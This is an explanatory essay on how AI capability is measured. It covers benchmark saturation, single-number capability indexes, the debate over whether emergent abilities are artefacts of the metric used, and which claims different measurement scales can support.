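# Measuring emergent AI capabilities: single scores, units and new categories

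## What a single measure of AI capability would have to do

A measure of AI capability is a number that represents how much an AI system can do. Developers publish such numbers when they release a system, and forecasters plot them against time. Most describe performance on one test, but a few are meant to summarize a system's general ability in a single figure that rises smoothly as systems improve. Some abilities, however, seem to appear abruptly. Smaller systems lack them, larger ones have them, and extrapolation from the smaller systems did not predict them. Researchers call these emergent abilities. It is unclear whether a single smoothly rising figure can reflect them, or what an evaluator should do on noticing a kind of ability that no existing test covers. Both problems belong partly to machine learning and partly to the theory of measurement, which physicists and psychologists had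 already developed for their own fields.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good a language model (a system that produces text) is at arithmetic, coding and translation. She writes 200 sums, 100 programming problems and 100 sentences to translate, and decides beforehand how to score each set. She now has three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare systems. The rule that turns the model's outputs into a number is the metric. For the sums it might be the share of answers that are exactly right, for the programs the share that run correctly, and for the translations the overlap in wording with a translator's version.

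The choice of metric can matter a great deal. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, give the example of an algorithm that looks for a rare disease. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, an algorithm that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has it. A better metric for catching the disease would be something like the share of sick patients the algorithm identifies. That choice is easy because everyone agrees on what the algorithm is for. A general-purpose language model has no such agreed purpose, so the right metric is much less obvious.

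A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, and a score on one test is only evidence of it. Suppose a model gets 40% on a set of sums because it often writes "twelve" where the marking rule accepts only "12". It may still add perfectly well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, a system can have a capability (competence) without showing it (performance), so a failed test does not prove that the competence is missing. It is not obvious what "trying" means for a language model, so in practice evaluators state the test conditions: which instructions the model received, which tools it could use, and how much computation it could use for an answer.

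Model size means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. If a developer trains the same kind of model in five sizes, an evaluator can plot each score against size. Arithmetic would look like an emergent ability if its score were near zero for the four smaller models and 80% for the largest, and the first four results gave no sign of the jump.

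The evaluator now has three scores for each model and may notice that models with good scores on one benchmark tend to have good scores on the others. She may suspect a common cause in the form of a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a statistician infers from a pattern of scores. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares the situation to reading a thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. For most benchmarks, nobody has that understanding. If an evaluator gives 1,000 questions to 100 models and ranks the models by the share they get right, she has scored them, in Truong and Koyejo's terms. Whether she has measured anything depends on what produces the scores, whether it is one thing or several, and how much of the difference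 between any two models' scores is noise.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a similar distinction between performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a particular test, and capability-oriented evaluation, which aims to identify the latent factors that cause differences between test results. Capability-oriented evaluation needs results from many different tasks, because any one task mixes several abilities. Even 3 + 4 − 1, an example from Jo and Wilson, requires both addition and subtraction. A model that gets it wrong may lack either skill, or have both and make a slip, and it scores zero in each case. Averaging the scores does not remove this ambiguity. As Jo and Wilson point out, a plain average already assumes that every question is equally informative about the ability being measured, which is an implicit theory of capability.

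### Why forecasters want one score

Forecasters need a summary figure partly because individual benchmarks soon stop being useful. If each one lasted twenty years, forecasters could follow arithmetic on one chart and translation on another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level observed on it. They examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, about 43% had already saturated.

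Akhtar and colleagues compute their index of saturation from *R*, the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is exp(−*R*²), so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the noise, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues compute the error using the square root of the number of questions, 100, so that a few very large benchmarks don't look artificially precise. The standard error is then about 4 points, *R* is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which is high. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be about 0.4 points and the index practically zero. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on a judgement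 about noise. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full question count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but their order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, so the ranking seems more reliable than the count.

A benchmark can also saturate before models have mastered the task. If it has too few questions, or some of its answer keys are wrong, it can stop separating models that still differ in ability.

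When developers stop reporting a benchmark, forecasters who track it get no new data points. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, although both were standard for earlier models. They report harder tests instead, probably because the older ones are saturated, though the same paper warns that a developer can also leave out a benchmark because of cost or an unflattering result.

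Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of capability, so a harder replacement can't be used to compare earlier, weaker models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Strong recent models would all do so well on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, that their scores would not distinguish them.

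Tests of different difficulty can be placed on a common scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test. The old and new models have no test in common, but the middling model connects them, so a statistical procedure can place all three models and both tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, and by extending that trend they projected a score of around 4.4 in October 2028, compared with about 2.65 for GPT-5. Such a projection requires a common scale, which also lets forecasters check whether progress is speeding up. A string of saturated benchmarks cannot show this, because several tests may saturate in quick succession only because they were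 similarly difficult.

Scores of this kind are now in regular use. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a continuously updated version of the same method. Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as higher than expected from an earlier trend. The main alternative is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks it can complete (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

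To support a claim that a system is "above the trend", a single score has to compare systems that never took the same test. A one-point gain must also represent the same improvement this year as it did three years ago, or the slope of the trend line is meaningless. The score should also respond when systems acquire an ability that none of the older tests measured, which may be the case forecasters care about most. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption behind their own score, that one number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, is "of course not the case". They say they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether it would give informative results. They also say it is unclear what a score of 3 means.

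### The problem as Perrier stated it

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation is a collection of local practices whose results nobody can properly compare, and that the field needs a general theory of measurement like those in other sciences. One of his reasons is that valid measures might help people forecast emergent abilities by noticing their early signs and tracking them quantitatively. Even a rigorous theory, he says, would not guarantee that complex emergent capabilities can be "simply rendered using a single (or simple) measure", but it would give better grounds for handling categories that are uncertain or still changing. Proving that a property has no sound measure would also be useful, because people will struggle to control what they cannot measure.

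The second difficulty Perrier raises is that the right units and categories may not be known in advance. A unit is what one point of a score amounts to. A category is a named kind of ability that people score or track separately. If a coding model begins to find security holes in software, an evaluator has to decide whether this is more coding or something that needs its own name and test. Perrier wants a systematic method for creating or positing units and categories, "rather than arbitrarily deciding to anoint a new capability, risk class or effect". An evaluator who posits a category introduces it provisionally and says what evidence would make her keep it or drop it.

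The paper is a sketch, with no experiments and no worked example of a new category, so it establishes the problem more firmly than it establishes a solution. It also conflates several claims. "Emergent capabilities need more than one measure" could mean that these capabilities arrive too suddenly for a smooth score, that they vary independently of other abilities, that the score has no meaningful unit, or that they deserve their own name. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

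### Four questions

The examples below are all invented, and each keeps to the evaluator and her models.

A sudden jump in results from one model to the next can come from the metric rather than the ability. Suppose five models of increasing size get 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of sums right. If the evaluator reports only whether each model passed a mark of 75%, the results are fail, fail, fail, pass, pass, and a steady improvement looks sudden. Even a real jump does not by itself show, as some people argue, that no single index can track the ability. If arithmetic, coding and translation all jump between the fourth model and the fifth under any reasonable metric, one number can still describe every model, because the three abilities jumped together.

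Abilities fall on one dimension if a single number for each model is enough to predict its results on all the tasks, apart from noise. This condition can fail even when no ability jumps suddenly. Suppose one family of models is strong in coding and another in translation, and both improve smoothly with size. No single number can show which family is ahead, because the answer is different for the two tasks.

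A score can show whether AI progress is speeding up only if equal steps in the score mean equal steps in ability. Suppose three models released a year apart come out in the same order on every task, so one dimension seems enough, and an evaluator scores them 2, 3 and 4. Squaring those scores gives 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the order but turns steady progress into accelerating progress. The difference hardly matters for a leaderboard, but a forecaster needs information beyond the models' order to tell which set of scores is right.

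Statistics alone can't determine whether an ability should have its own category. Suppose skill at breaking into computers rises in exact step with skill at coding in every model tested. The two form one statistical dimension, but a regulator could still have good reason to track hacking separately, because it causes different harm and requires different precautions. Conversely, the data might show a second dimension that reflects only which models write their numbers as words. In that case, it would be better to fix the scoring rule than to report a new ability.

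## Emergence: whether the jump is in the ability or in the metric

An emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack, larger models have and extrapolation does not predict. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022). On a graph of score against model size, the score stays flat at the level of guessing, then climbs well above it.

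Their examples come from models of 2020 to 2022, which developers have since replaced. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems at every size below 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters to rise above that level. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required an even larger model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, without making the design change they had suggested.

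The definition combines three claims: the ability is absent and then present, it appears sharply, and it appears unpredictably. These claims need not all hold at once. Water, for example, boils abruptly but predictably. A sharp change is a problem for a score that is supposed to rise smoothly, while unpredictability makes the score hard to extrapolate.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. In early research, training a model on written instructions helped it with new tasks only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The 68-billion threshold therefore describes one way of training at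 one time, and may be a poor guide to the ability itself.

### A stricter meaning of the word

Researchers who study complex systems usually mean something else by emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call a property emergent only if it allows a new, much shorter description of the system that still predicts its behavior. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules. The change that makes the shorter description possible need not be abrupt.

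Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organization that comes with size, a rapid change such as a phase transition, compressed representations that the model itself uses, new internal building blocks, and the reuse of an ability on other tasks. Most of these require looking inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On their view, until somebody finds what changed inside the network, perhaps a general procedure for carrying digits, the jump is known only as a change in scores. People also date emergence loosely. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, when accuracy was 8%, but a user who wanted a working adder would have needed the 175-billion-parameter model.

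McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He writes that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and argues that the debates over metrics miss what emergence in neural networks is. He may be right about the word, but a forecaster still needs to know whether scores will jump and whether she can predict the jump. Krakauer and colleagues observe that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), use the looser sense of emergence, which is also the sense at issue in the debate over metrics.

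### How a metric could produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a steady improvement can look like a sudden one. Their explanation has four premises:

1. The chance that a model gets a single step of the task right rises smoothly with model size.
2. The metric gives credit only if every step is right.
3. The test has too few questions to detect very low success rates.
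4. Few large models exist, so the graph has wide gaps just where the score climbs.

If all four hold, the graph will look flat and then steep even though no model differs abruptly from the next size down.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in arithmetic often digits. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one, so a lower loss means a higher probability. Researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore write the loss as (*N*/*c*)ᵅ, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* and α are constants for that family of models, and α is negative. The chance of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. If the answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance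 of getting all of them right is *p*ᴸ.

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

On a task with ten independent steps, raising the accuracy on each step, *p*, from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. The smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80. If the evaluator counts wrong steps instead, the same models improve linearly with *p*, without a sudden jump.

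The size of the test matters because weaker models rarely succeed under strict marking. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.5 would solve about one ten-step problem in a thousand. On a test of 200 problems, it would score zero about four times out of five, and the evaluator might conclude that it can't do the task at all. Large gaps in size between the tested models also make the climb look steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

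"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that errors are not independent. If a model that gets one digit right is more likely to get the others right, it will produce more perfect answers than *p*ᴸ predicts, and the curve will be less steep. In the extreme case where one correct digit guarantees the rest, the exact-match score is *p* and the metric no longer produces a jump. The formula shows how a metric could produce a jump, but data are needed to determine how much of any particular jump it explains.

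Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the model picks only one answer. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict marking hides gradual progress, and called this explanation incomplete at best, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking has its own cut-off. A model that gives the right option a probability of 34% and a wrong one 36% scores zero, and a tiny shift between them raises the score to one. This explains a jump on one question, but over a thousand questions the individual jumps should average out to a gradual rise, unless models cross the cut-off on most of them at about the same model size, which would itself need explaining.

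### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first collected GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they marked answers of four or five digits as right or wrong, they got the familiar jump. They then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, and scores improved smoothly with model size. This comparison is their best evidence, because only the marking changed. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under right-or-wrong marking. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts.

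"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. It identifies candidate jumps by dividing the difference between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. A family that scores 0, 1, 2 and 80 gets a high value, and one that scores 0, 27, 54 and 80 gets a low one. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, only 4 metrics did, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

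The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, because most jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. They also rescored LaMDA on tasks where its score had jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

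In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, which they chose because nobody, as far as they knew, had seen sudden abilities there. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, a reconstruction ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every character in a set was right. This shows that a metric is enough to create a jump, but not that the published jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of the abilities people had announced.

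### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written after the first criticisms appeared, Wei objects to replacing strict metrics with lenient ones. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei doubts that giving 37 partial credit would help test the ability to add, and any rule for awarding partial credit would be arbitrary.

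He can grant that the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly and that the jump comes from requiring every step to be right. He objects that this requirement is often what people care about. If a program runs only when all ten of its parts are correct, then a model whose chance of getting each part right rises from 0.8 to 0.99 goes from producing a working program about one time in nine to about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which might themselves have thresholds. Both sides can be right in a case like this, because the model improved gradually while its usefulness jumped, and a score meant to track usefulness should jump too.

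Wei also answers two complaints about the graphs. Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the size, and some critics suspected that this created the sharp bend. He redrew the arithmetic results on a linear scale and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The other complaint is that the graphs leave gaps between model sizes. He accepts that with enough intermediate sizes the curve would probably be continuous, but argues that its low part would still be flat, so anyone extrapolating from it would miss the rise. This is a fair defence of the claim that the rise is unpredictable, but it concedes much of the claim that the rise is sharp.

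### Whether each step really improves smoothly

The premise that per-step success rises smoothly is the easiest to dispute, because the evidence for it concerns averages. Power laws describe a model's loss averaged over all kinds of text, but the argument depends on the loss on the tokens of one particular task, such as the digits of a sum. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explicitly distinguish the two in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The probability of a correct answer follows from the loss on that answer, which is a different quantity from the average training loss.

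Wei shows that on BIG-Bench problems that involve rewriting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answer follows one trend for smaller models and then bends sharply for larger ones. He also shows tasks on which several metrics that give partial credit all rise steeply at the same model size. A strict metric cannot fully explain these cases.

Du and colleagues looked for jumps more systematically. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each and tested copies saved along the way on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes but equal loss got about the same scores, so in these experiments size seemed to matter mainly through its effect on loss.

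On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was about the same in both languages. Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

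Du and colleagues also checked whether the marking was responsible for the threshold. For the two sets of exam questions, they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score also changed at that point, but it had already been improving before then, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Du and colleagues warn that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. Suppose a model faces four options and gives 70% to a wrong one and 10% to each of the others. Its Brier score is 1.32, where lower is better. If it learns only to give each option 25%, the score falls to 0.75, although it still cannot tell which option is right. The smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could also partly reflect the model becoming less confident in wrong answers.

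The evidence from Du and colleagues has limits. Scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, which is closer to a change in slope than a sudden jump. They tried continuous metrics only on the exam questions, so strict marking remains a possible explanation for the word problems. The 2.2 figure also depends on their training text and tokenizer, so another developer could not simply look for the same number. Even so, the exam-question result is hard to explain by the choice of metric alone.

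### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers can also test for smoothness by tracking a single model during training. The best-known case involves induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, so a model that has processed "Mrs Dalloway" once will predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The reduction in loss from using earlier text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and the induction heads formed at the same time.

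Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes of this kind cause the jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of small open models with many copies saved during training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one task the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability it gave to the correct next digit stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Since the answer is a single token and the measure is a probability, neither the exponent in *p*ᴸ nor a pass mark can have produced this jump.

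To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues used copies of the network saved just before and just after the jump. They transferred attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one, leaving the rest of the earlier network unchanged. Transferring the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the ability. Transferring the pattern of a single head did not, because the task needed several patterns together, including one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. They found similar behaviour in three other tasks.

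A second experiment suggests how sudden learning can coexist with smooth average loss. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to compute 16 outputs, each of which depended on 3 of 16 inputs. The loss fell in a series of drops, and each drop came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one output. When the researchers built in the right attention pattern from the start, the network learned almost immediately and without plateaus. Natural text presumably contains a vast number of such patterns. If a model learns each of them suddenly but at different times, its average loss could still fall smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, by Michaud and others, as a possible source of real emergence.

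Hong and Hong (2025) present much weaker evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Its loss fell smoothly, but at around 230 to 250 passes through training the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and it began to invent fewer words. Hong and Hong say that their measures avoid arbitrary cut-offs, but their jump may be the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, because they count a word as correct only if the whole word appears in the training text. To write "you", for example, a model has to get three characters right in a row, which is *p*ᴸ again with *L* = 3.

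These results concern changes over time within a single training run, so they don't show directly that abilities jump with model size. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, and that all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Comparing finished models would therefore show both failures and successes at the small sizes but only successes at the large ones.

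### Differences between runs of the same model

Developers set a network's initial weights at random and usually shuffle the training data at random too. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Most graphs of score against model size show only one run at each size, so a reader can't tell whether a difference in score comes from the size or the seed.

In a hypothetical case, each model either has an ability or lacks it, and the share of training runs that acquire it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. An evaluator who trains hundreds of models at each size will see the average score rise in a straight line. If she trains only one model at each size, she may see fail, fail, fail, pass, pass, and report that the ability emerges at the fourth size. A colleague who does the same with different random seeds may report that it emerges at the second.

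In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs handling the longer numbers and the others mostly failing. On a similar counting task, they could pick one seed whose scores rose almost linearly with size and another whose scores jumped. For addition, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

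This complicates both sides of the debate. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two clusters remained. The smoother metric did not turn the failures into near-successes. But the size at which a single run jumps is partly due to chance, so it makes little sense to call it the size at which the ability becomes possible. When they varied depth, there seemed to be a minimum size for the ability at three layers, where the successful cluster suddenly appeared. Most runs still failed at three layers, however, and the visible breakthrough came at larger sizes.

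Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply, and doubts that any change of metric would make such a curve smooth. The same approach suggests a possible explanation. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found size ranges where average accuracy fell as networks grew, because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising. It is not known whether this explains Wei's cases, because nobody has trained those large models hundreds of times.

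In a test closer to a real language model, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model, scrambled its last layers, and retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all 80 runs scored about 25% or better. For the larger 1.5-billion-parameter version, 10% was enough for runs to consistently avoid scores near zero.

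The low-scoring runs lacked the ability to answer in the required form, by choosing one of the options. The jump was real, and it persisted when the researchers used loss instead of accuracy, but it was mostly a jump in following the exam's format. An evaluator who read it as a sudden gain in knowledge would have misidentified the capability. Format probably does not explain everything that Du and colleagues saw, since one of their steadily improving benchmarks used a similar multiple-choice format.

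Averaging over seeds doesn't always remove a jump either. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions and varied the share of training sentences that pointed to the correct grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, the average over 80 runs jumped from near zero to about 80%. All of this evidence comes from small or partly retrained networks, because repeating the training of a leading model would cost far too much. It is still unclear whether the largest models vary as much between seeds.

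### Predicting a jump beforehand

A curve that looks smooth once all its points are plotted may have been impossible to predict from half of them. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly show smoothness in hindsight. They took jumps that people had already noticed and found metrics under which the jumps disappeared. They also warn about searching for jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (they put it at a million), so a few would probably show a jump by chance. Having so many metrics to choose from also makes it easy to find a smooth one afterwards.

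A forecaster must first choose a metric. Wei and colleagues tried a natural candidate, the loss on the correct answer, on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose official scores were flat. This was a useful sign that something was happening, but they could not tell from it at what size the official scores would rise. Wei later called it an open question whether one could predict a large model's loss from small models and then convert it into an exact-match score.

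Exact-match scores are hard to forecast partly because the formula turns a small error in a smooth quantity, per-step accuracy, into a large error in the score that users care about. Suppose a forecaster predicts that next year's model will get each of ten steps right with probability 0.9, give or take 0.05. Her forecast for the exact-match score then runs from 20% to 60%, even before she allows for dependence between the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues sensibly recommend continuous metrics for forecasting and much larger test sets where a strict metric is necessary, which would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

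Loss thresholds would help if a forecaster knew them in advance. Developers can predict a planned model's average loss fairly well, so once Du and colleagues had found the threshold at 2.2, they could in principle have predicted whether the next model trained on the same data would cross it. But they found the threshold by training models that crossed it, so a forecaster can't get one this way for an ability that no model has yet.

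Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that forecasters should often predict a probability. Zhao and colleagues say that anyone extrapolating to larger models should predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will do. With enough small runs, a forecaster might see the share of successes rise from 10% to 30% and reasonably expect a higher share at the next size, but she still couldn't say whether the single large model a developer trains will succeed. Baherwani and colleagues add a likely cause, the learning of particular attention patterns, but their method takes those patterns from a copy of the model that already has the ability, so it can explain a jump only after it has happened.

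The most promising early sign that Zhao and colleagues mention comes from Snell and others, who found in 2024 that extra training on a specific task can make the jump appear at smaller model sizes. A developer could use this to look for abilities that a model is close to having. But the developer would have to know which task to train on, and, as Wei points out, nobody has tested every possible task. An ability that no benchmark covers can therefore surprise everyone even if it develops gradually.

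## The conditions under which one number can represent capability

On a task with many independent steps, accuracy per step and the share of tasks completed always rank models the same way, because one rises whenever the other does. But the gaps between models differ on the two measures, since a modest gain in accuracy per step can produce a jump in the share of tasks completed. Anyone who claims that an ability jumped, and not merely a score, therefore needs a reason to trust the gaps on one measure over those on the other. Measurement theory studies when such reasons exist.

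### Numbers that preserve relations

The most influential account is the representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in 1971 in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, the theory starts from things and the observable relations between them. For example, one rod is longer than another, and two rods laid end to end may match a third. A measure of length gives longer rods larger numbers and gives two joined rods the sum of their numbers. Measurement theorists call a mapping that preserves such relations a homomorphism.

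In measuring AI capability, the simplest relation between models is "at least as capable as". If an evaluator can tell which of any two models is more capable, there is an easy way to turn the ranking into numbers, which Rizza (2025) describes in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*. The evaluator gives the first model any positive number. Each later model gets half a point more than the highest number so far if it is more capable than all the earlier ones, half the lowest number so far if it is less capable than all of them, and the average of its two neighbours' numbers if it falls in between.

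Say the models, from weakest to strongest, are A, B, C and D. If she starts from 1 and takes them in the order A, D, B, C, their scores are A = 1, B = 1.25, C = 1.375 and D = 1.5. If she takes them in the order C, B, A, D, the scores are A = 0.25, B = 0.5, C = 1 and D = 1.5. Both sets preserve the ranking, but the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C in the first set and half of it in the second, so the sizes of the steps depend only on the order in which she takes the models.

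In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) describe representation and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of measurement. The representation problem is whether any numbers preserve the observed relations. The uniqueness problem is how much the numbers can vary while still preserving those relations.

### Which claims survive a change of numbers

The usual classification of answers to the uniqueness problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that measurement comes in several kinds, which differ in the changes of number they permit. The AI examples in this table are Perrier's:

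| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Type of network |
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Order and relative differences | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | A hypothetical capability score |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

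A claim about the things measured is meaningful, in this theory's sense, only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity the same. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of saying that today is "twice as warm" as yesterday. Whether that is true depends on whether the thermometer uses Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the claim is partly about the thermometer.

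The claim "B is better than A" needs only an ordinal scale. If B scores 4 and A scores 2, an evaluator can square both scores or take their logarithms and B will still be ahead.

The claim that progress sped up compares two differences, so it needs an interval scale. Suppose the best model scored 10 one year, 20 the next and 40 the year after. Changing each score *x* to 2*x* + 5 gives 25, 45 and 85, and the second gain is still twice the first. An ordinal scale also permits squaring and logarithms, which can turn steady progress into acceleration or the reverse.

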